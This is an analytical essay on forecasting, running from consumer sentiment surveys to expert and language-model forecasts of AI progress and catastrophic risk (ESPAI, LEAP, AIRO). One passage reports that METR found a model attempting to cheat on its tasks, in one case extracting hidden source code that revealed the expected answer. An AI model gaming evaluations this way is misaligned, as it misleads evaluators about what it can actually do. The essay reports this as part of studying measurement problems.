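Economists watch consumer sentiment mainly because they expect people who feel worse about the economy to spend less. The Michigan index fell to record lows in June 2022 and May 2026, yet American households' inflation-adjusted spending rose by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. A forecaster who relied on the index would have wrongly predicted a slump in spending.

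Part of the gap comes from the Michigan survey's switch from telephone to web. The Chicago Fed's estimate of the error in the index would account for most of the gloom, but smaller estimates of the switch's effect leave much of it unexplained. The record low of 2022 came two years before the switch, so the switch cannot explain the beginning of the gap.

Party loyalty is another common explanation. People tend to rate the economy better when their own party is in power, whatever has happened to their income. After the midterm elections in November 2026, the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that its consumer confidence index had jumped from 91.9 to 103.3. Morningstar's *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November, Conference Board Says* (2026) notes that economists had expected 92.2. Econbrowser's *November Confidence Boost Interpreted* (2026) attributes the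 jump to the expectations of Democrats and independents, presumably because of the elections.

Suppose that Democrats, Republicans and independents each make up a third of a survey. If scores rise after an election by 25 points among Democrats and 10 among independents but don't change among Republicans, the average rises by almost 12 points. Nobody has more money than the month before, so there is little reason to expect more spending.

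But the election does not fully explain the index's rise that November. The current conditions part of the index rose by 13.7 points, more than the total, so expectations must have risen by less. Fergus McCormick, a Conference Board economist, attributed the gain to views of present and future job prospects and suggested that the end of the election campaign had reduced uncertainty. People's views of the present can be partisan too, so these figures are not enough to separate the explanations.

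The University of Michigan's index rose much less, from 48.0 in October to 51.5 in November, a change that was not statistically significant. Econbrowser finds a much less sharp split between the parties in the Michigan survey. *US Consumer Mood Rises to 51 in November* (Petrov, 2026) reported the university's first estimate for the month as 51.0. In November, the Michigan index was barely above its 2022 record low, while the other survey of American households was back at its January 2025 level.

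The Conference Board survey puts more weight on jobs, while the Michigan survey puts more on personal finances and whether it is a good time to buy expensive goods. When jobs are plentiful but prices are high, the same household could give optimistic answers to the first and pessimistic answers to the second. Michigan respondents expected prices to rise by 3.7 percent over the following year, down from 4.7 percent in October, which fits the idea that prices strongly affect the survey's index.

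Party loyalty explains sudden jumps in sentiment better than it explains four years of gloom. When one party takes over from another, its supporters become more cheerful and their opponents less so, and the two changes partly cancel in the average. The gap between sentiment and spending also lasted through a Democratic presidency and into a Republican one. High prices better explain why the gap lasted, because people can resent them and still pay them. The way the surveys count people may also matter, because each household counts about equally in a sentiment index but rich households account for much more of the spending. Total spending can therefore grow while most households feel worse off.

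### What an AI panel would share

The usual explanation for the success of business surveys is that respondents report on their own firms. Lehmann cites several recent studies which found that companies' expectations depend more on information about the firm itself than on news about the economy, and this helps explain why surveys add information to official data. ZEW's record suggests that own-firm knowledge is less important for forecasts six to twelve months ahead, since its analysts lacked it and still did about as well as ifo's companies.

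An AI panel could include both kinds of respondents, but neither comparison covers a forecast for 2047. The economic evidence only covers forecasts up to about a year ahead, and at that horizon SPF forecasts have already lost most of their advantage over simple rules.

Speed explains more of the surveys' success in describing the present. The German studies found that official data became more informative than ifo's survey within the same quarter, and in Koenig's test the PMI improved only slightly on a model with jobs, sales and production data. An AI panel would mostly lack this advantage in tracking technical progress, because developers publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model. A survey wave can therefore be out of date before it closes, as part of LEAP's was in May 2026.

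A panel could be faster than other sources on matters that nobody measures well or often, such as how much AI speeds up research inside companies. If enough people at the leading companies took part, respondents could report on this every quarter, long before economists find the effect in productivity statistics.

Economic survey results are rarely revised, which helps economists more than it would help an AI panel. A forecaster can use a PMI from 1995 without wondering whether ISM has since changed it. An AI panel's raw answers would be equally stable, but its headline figures might change if the answers were reprocessed. When AI Impacts reprocessed the 2022 answers, its date for HLMI moved by a year. Publishing the individual answers and the code would let outsiders recalculate the whole series by one method.

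Business surveys also benefit from many past comparisons with outcomes. Koenig needed data from 217 quarters to establish that a PMI of about 47 corresponds to zero growth in factory output and a PMI of about 40 to zero growth in GDP. Two decades later, many readers still took 50 as the threshold for growth in the whole economy. An AI panel that asked a question every quarter for three years would have 12 readings, far too few to show what pace of progress each reading corresponds to.

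Koenig also warns that ISM counts every firm equally, so its index can miss a change concentrated in a few large companies. The ifo Institute reduces this problem by giving more weight to firms with more employees or higher sales. AI development is more concentrated than manufacturing, since a handful of companies build the most capable models. If progress suddenly accelerated at two of them, the results from a panel of 300 equally weighted experts would barely change until experts outside those companies heard about it.

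## How accurate AI forecasts have been so far

Koenig could work out what a PMI reading means by comparing it with the GDP and factory output figures that the US government regularly published. AI has no such official series. Anyone checking expert AI forecasts against measured outcomes has to choose among several imperfect measures, and the choice affects how accurate the experts look.

### Measures to check a panel against

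Benchmark scores are the most plentiful evidence for checking AI forecasts, and a forecast that AI will score 60 percent on some test by December can be clearly judged right or wrong. But the test can change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that a single update to OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, changed most of the test's tasks. Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 25 percent for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Epoch AI's best measurement was closer to 18.7 percent.

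A high benchmark score may also overstate how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models that ranked highest on its index of benchmark results.

METR's time horizon is in hours, so it has no ceiling of 100 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, skilled people try the task, and the average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean) becomes its length t. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

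chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

The model's chance of success is one half when t equals H, so H is its 50 percent horizon. The parameter b describes how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is 1.39/b doublings shorter than H. The gap can be large. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours.

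Time horizon estimates are least certain for the most capable models. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Analysis choices matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, or little more than a month of progress at the same rate.

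Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and scored its attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast error of one doubling can therefore be a much larger miss in one part of the scale than in another.

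Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check, unlike most paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this kind of horizon with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam converts benchmark scores to METR's scale and gets an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at 12 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because some tasks that staff give AI may be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach an 80 percent success rate at any task length.

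METR has begun to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's time horizon measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. On tasks with checkable answers, progress has not slowed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

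Adoption and investment figures cover effects that benchmarks miss. But the data on adoption are patchy, and early estimates can be far off, as with generative AI's share of work hours. Investment is a poor check on expectations because companies invest based on expectations. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert forecast that large data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. If that comes true, it will show that companies kept building but not whether they were right to, and LEAP's panelists disagree about whether the boom is a bubble.

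AI companies' internal records are the closest equivalent to a factory's order book. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of coding agents, the experiments it runs and the lines of code it changes. But a company can stop publishing such data at any time, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

### A tournament from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

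Four of these were about AI. Three asked about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The other asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

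| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because the rapid improvement of language models caused all of them. It is therefore fairer to treat the misses as one mistake, underestimating that improvement, which both groups made and the superforecasters made more badly. If the outcomes had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' estimates and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

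General caution does not explain why superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so accuracy averaged over many subjects is a poor measure of accuracy on AI.

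The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it was more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend. These results are a good reason to publish a panel's median with a simple trend line next to it.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, AI Digest invited readers of its AI newsletter to forecast that year's progress. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI scored the results. The last column in the table shows the median forecaster's expected gain divided by the actual gain, so 1 is a perfect forecast and anything lower is an underestimate.

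| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Expected gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
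| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |

On the five benchmarks, forecasters predicted 90 percent of the actual gain on average, much better than participants in the 2022 tournament did. Possible reasons are that the forecasts covered one year instead of two or three, that the forecasters followed AI closely, and that they had seen two years of fast progress. They also judged their own uncertainty roughly correctly. The ranges that some gave as having an 80 percent chance of containing the answer did contain it 81 percent of the time, on average across the benchmarks.

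While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards.

Forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They underestimated the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, and only 58 percent of their ranges contained the true figure. Part of the reason was an outdated starting value. The companies' actual revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about 6.4 billion dollars. But even tripling that rate, at the high end of the growth many forecasters assumed, gives only 19.2 billion, which is still too low. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important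 problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The company raised three of them. The median forecaster had put the chance of an increase at 65 percent for autonomy, 60 percent for cybersecurity and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP has been running for less than two years and most of its questions have not resolved, but the early results are all in the same direction.

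In late 2025, the median expert in Wave 4 predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, only about three more than the forecast for 2026. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

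During Wave 8, the record for METR's 80 percent horizon rose from 1.5 to 3.1 hours. In that wave, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. Starting from 1.5 hours, the experts' forecast implies a doubling every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. At the four-month pace of recent models, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The median expert therefore seems to have extended the old trend after progress had sped up.

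The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80 percent horizon would reach 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, it passed 8 hours around October 2026. That date is only an extrapolation, and METR has since changed its tasks, but Naam's conversion gives an even earlier date.

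The Wave 5 forecasts that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028 or 2030 were also too slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since reported that 17 AI entries rank above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. If the chance of success is the same each year, the median forecast implies only about a 7 percent chance within the first 14 months.

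These cases may make the panel look worse than it is, because a question with a distant deadline can resolve early only if the event happens. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives a 60 percent chance to each of 100 events happening by 2040, and five have happened by 2026. None of the other 95 can count as a miss yet, so someone who scores only the resolved questions will see that every event happened and wrongly conclude that the panel is too cautious. A similar bias affects forecasts of record scores, because a single new model can exceed a forecast at any time, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until its date arrives.

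A fair test scores all questions with the same deadline together. AI Digest's survey did this for 2025 and found much smaller errors on benchmarks than LEAP's early cases suggest. LEAP's questions about the end of 2026 will allow its first large test of this kind. Still, the misses on METR's horizon and the Millennium problems are too large for selection to fully explain.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

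If accurate short-run forecasters also had better judgment about the long run, a panel could give their long-run answers more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute tested one part of this idea by sorting the tournament's participants into quartiles by accuracy and comparing their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and concern about these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

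Short-run accuracy may still matter despite this result. With 169 participants, a study can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.2 or more. But 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A good explanation, from Epoch AI, is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away.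 A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

Questions on which superforecasters and experts disagree would be more useful, but one outcome can be much stronger evidence than the other. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

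The group that forecast best in the past may not do so again. In the tournament, experts were closer to the outcomes than superforecasters on all four AI questions. On LEAP's later questions about METR's time horizon and ForecastBench, superforecasters expected faster progress and were closer. Individuals with strong records can also be wrong. Cotra came third of 421 in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, her median forecast for METR's longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

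### When the bias changes

A constant bias, like a constant effect of question wording, cancels out when survey waves are compared. The record so far suggests that the bias in AI forecasts changes over time.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. As Sarma and colleagues recount, actual scores were at first far higher than either AI experts or superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. The two groups' forecasts would have moved by different amounts between rounds even if both had seen the same evidence.

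When experts learn from past forecasting errors, the change in their answers can look like a response to news about AI. Suppose a well-informed observer would forecast a score of 60 percent in both survey waves, but the panel starts out 20 points too low and answers 40. After seeing how wrong its earlier forecasts were, the panel cuts its bias to 5 points and answers 55. The experts' beliefs have risen by 15 points even though the outlook for AI hasn't changed. Some of the rise in LEAP's answers on the Technological Richter Scale may be a correction of this sort.

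Bias can also grow when progress speeds up. A panel that always assumes METR's horizon doubles every seven months will make correct year-ahead forecasts while that is true. If the doubling time then falls to four months, the horizon grows eightfold in a year while the panel expects 3.3-fold growth, so its forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4. The panel's expected pace stays the same between waves, although the real pace has nearly doubled. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, so this problem is more than hypothetical.

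A panel can watch for both effects by including a few questions in every wave that resolve within six months and publishing the median forecast's error. If the panel's short-run forecasts are consistently about 30 percent too low, a shift in its forecasts for 2040 probably reflects new evidence. If the error shrinks from 30 percent to 5 percent while the long-run forecasts rise, some of that rise probably comes from the panel correcting its habit of forecasting too low.

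## Tracking expert views on catastrophic risk

A panel can measure its own bias on questions that resolve within months, but not on the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, that will barely favour an expert who put the chance at 1 percent over one who put it at 10 percent. If one does happen, the result will come too late to be useful.

Some of the best-known people in the field doubt that such numbers mean much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but quotes him saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Other estimates in the article range from 99.99 percent, by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. AI Impacts replies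 that governments already act on guesses about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate a technology. It adds that researchers' rough answers at least disproved the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. A panel can measure how worried researchers are, and how that changes, even if their forecasts are inaccurate.

### Similar numbers, different events

In every published wave of ESPAI, the median researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome like human extinction. In one question, respondents divide 100 percent among the possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent when the cause given was "future AI advances", with or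 without a 100-year limit. It was 10 percent when the cause given was human inability to control advanced AI, although losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction.

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert gave 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers a far smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. Hadshar reports that experts in the institute's 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities than LEAP's experts for a catastrophe on the larger scale.

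*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks against a threshold such as a million deaths.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | None | 10% |
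| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.35%, 5%, 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | One AI risk causes over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, for example | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

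ESPAI's 5 percent and LEAP's 2 percent do not form a trend because they are estimates for different events, neither of which includes the other. People could lose control of their future without mass deaths, and a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest in charge. ESPAI's main question also has no deadline. The same person could therefore answer 5 percent to ESPAI and 2 percent to LEAP's question about 2050 at the same time without contradiction.

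The tournament and LEAP are closer to a series because their questions cover nearly the same event and deadlines. But the two groups of experts were different people, and the tournament's had spent months debating with superforecasters, so the results don't reliably show whether concern has changed. The experts' median for 2100 is less than half what it was in 2022, which suggests falling concern. The 2030 forecasts suggest rising concern, because the 2022 experts gave 0.35 percent for a period of about eight and a half years and LEAP's gave 0.3 percent for four and a half. That raises the risk per year from about 0.04 to 0.07 percent.

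In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 35 percent of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may well have moved that far, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The surveys asked different people, and respondents who said slower progress would make them most optimistic did not necessarily support a slowdown.

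*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". LEAP's survey wave had closed three months earlier. If the institute asks its panel the same question again in the same words, it can find out whether ordinary experts have changed their views too.

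### When the median sits on a round number

People who can't calculate a probability tend to choose a round number, so many answers to a question about extinction are exactly 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent. The median is usually one of these values, and it can stay the same for years while opinion shifts on either side of it.

This seems to have happened in ESPAI. Between 2022 and 2023, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI stayed at 5 percent, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The share of researchers giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent, a drop of about four times its standard error. Yet the mean hardly moved on the question about "future AI advances", going from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. A reader could cite the same two waves to show either that researchers had become less worried or that they had not. Because the waves drew different samples, nobody can check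 which individuals changed their minds.

The table shows a made-up panel of 100 people in which 25 raise their estimates between two waves, ten from 1 to 5 percent and fifteen from 10 to 50 percent.

| | Answer 1% | Answer 5% | Answer 10% | Answer 50% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 10 | 5% | 10.1% |
| Wave 2 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 25 | 5% | 16.5% |

The median reflects none of this. But if only six people in the first wave had raised their estimates from 5 to 10 percent, the median would have doubled to 10 percent, and a newspaper could have reported that experts now saw twice the risk.

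An organiser should instead publish the shares of the panel above a few fixed levels. In the example, the share above 1 percent rises from 70 to 80, the share at 10 percent or more stays at 45, and the share at 50 percent or more rises from 10 to 25, so the main change was among people who were already worried. Shares also help when experts fall into separate camps, because a median between two camps may describe very few people in either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, so the survey is poor evidence of how large the camps are.

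The best way to track expert views on catastrophic risk is to measure how much each person's estimate changes, using a ratio when the probabilities are small. Going from 1 to 3 percent is a much bigger change of mind than going from 50 to 52 percent. When LEAP repeats its Wave 9 questions, it could publish the shares of people answering both times who at least doubled or at least halved their estimates. It would need a rule for anyone who answered zero, since their ratio can't be calculated.

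### Danger or speed

An expert may raise her estimate of catastrophic risk because she now thinks advanced AI is more dangerous or because she expects it sooner. LEAP's questions can separate these two reasons because Wave 9 also asked for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent in the slow scenario and 5 percent in the rapid one.

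If these were the only two possibilities, the overall figure of 2 percent would imply a 25 percent chance of rapid progress, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. If experts later raised that chance to 50 percent, their overall estimate would rise to 3 percent, even if none of them had changed their mind about how dangerous either kind of AI is. Medians don't combine exactly this way, and LEAP's scenarios allow for a middle course, but a panel that repeated all three questions could still tell roughly which belief had changed. By the end of 2030, people will also know which scenario came closer to what happened, so they can score that part of the forecast.

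*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 working paper, reports forecasts from 46 biology and biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Developers can run that test on every new model, so it is possible to tell which estimate applies without waiting for an epidemic.

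Smaller disasters offer another early check. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI event will cause 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. They gave an even chance that the first such event, if one happens by 2050, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31 percent by 2035. The outcome would show whether the panel judges AI accidents well. It would be much weaker evidence of how well the panel judges the risk of a catastrophe thousands of times larger, since some panelists expect warning events to lead to protective rules before anything on that scale happens.

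### Percentages or odds

In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how it asked the question. One group of college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who got a different prompt, a difference that would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

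AI Impacts doubts that this undermines ESPAI's 5 percent. A researcher who thought the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 or 50 percent, and it is hard to believe they all meant something minuscule. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers than those who hadn't, even though they had presumably come across other small risks. AI Impacts also points out that it knows of only one time the effect has appeared, and that the lower answers are not necessarily better.

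These are good reasons to think that few researchers secretly hold a one-in-a-million view. They are weaker for someone who has no number in mind until a questionnaire asks for one, because the format may then determine the number. LEAP's medians of 0.3 percent by 2030, and 0.08 percent under slow progress, show that experts use fractions of a percent when a question calls for them. An organiser could give a random half of the panel the odds version once to learn how much experts' answers depend on the format.

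### An audience at Harvard

Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk at Harvard. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience ESPAI's extinction question before and after the talk. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 percent band, around ten times the median of the researchers in ESPAI.

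The wording accounts for some of that gap. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven bands instead of a blank to fill in. But people who attend a talk about a book with that title are unlikely to be typical. Prior knowledge did not predict the audience's answers before the talk, which suggests that choosing to attend mattered more than expertise. Even a few such people will raise the mean of an expert survey. If five in a hundred respondents answer 50 percent instead of 5, the mean rises by more than two points, while the median may not move.

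After the talk, the audience's median moved up one 20-point band, to 60 to 80 percent, but 61 percent of the 89 people did not change their answer, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose by only about six points. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down, while two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares had an obvious interest in the result. Still, economists and policy specialists who rarely think about extinction could also change their estimates a lot after one persuasive talk, so the organisers of any panel that includes them should report their estimates separately from those of people who already knew the arguments.

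### Four language models, once a week

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in September 2026, that collects forecasts from language models instead of people. Each week, four models search the web and submit probabilities, each with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute chooses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their probabilities.

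| Catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). The institute justifies AIRO by arguing that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, and that models can answer many questions at many time horizons without tiring and take in new events every week. It presents AIRO as a supplement to human forecasts, not a replacement.

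The accuracy argument has gaps. The systems that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench were specialised. The leader, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, gathers current information and combines the forecasts of several models. AIRO picks its members for general capability, and Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised ones. The Forecasting Research Institute also has to extrapolate the superforecasters' accuracy from 2024. Skill at forecasting questions that resolve may not carry over to an unprecedented event, for models or people.

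AIRO's conditional forecasts need even more caution. The institute asked each model how risk would change if AI capabilities six months later were at the high end of what that model expected, and the risk estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, when the institute tested models on conditional questions, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. He also notes that AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If faster progress means more risk, as LEAP's experts and AIRO's models both expect, forecasters who underestimate progress will tend to underestimate risk too.

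As in human panels, turnover can shift AIRO's median, because its membership changes whenever a new model enters the top four. Suppose the two middle forecasts in September were 5.5 and 6.5 percent, which fits the published median of 6. If a newcomer with the same 1.5 percent forecast as Opus 5 then replaced GPT-6 Astra, the four forecasts would be 1.5, 1.5, 5.5 and 6.5, and the median would drop to 3.5 even if there were no news and no model had changed its forecast.

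Turnover may also push AIRO's median upward. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave ESPAI's question about "future AI advances" verbatim to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0 percent at the cheap end to 13.2 percent at the expensive end. Newer models did not give higher answers once he allowed for price. If capability itself raises the stated risk, though, AIRO's median will tend to climb as stronger models join.

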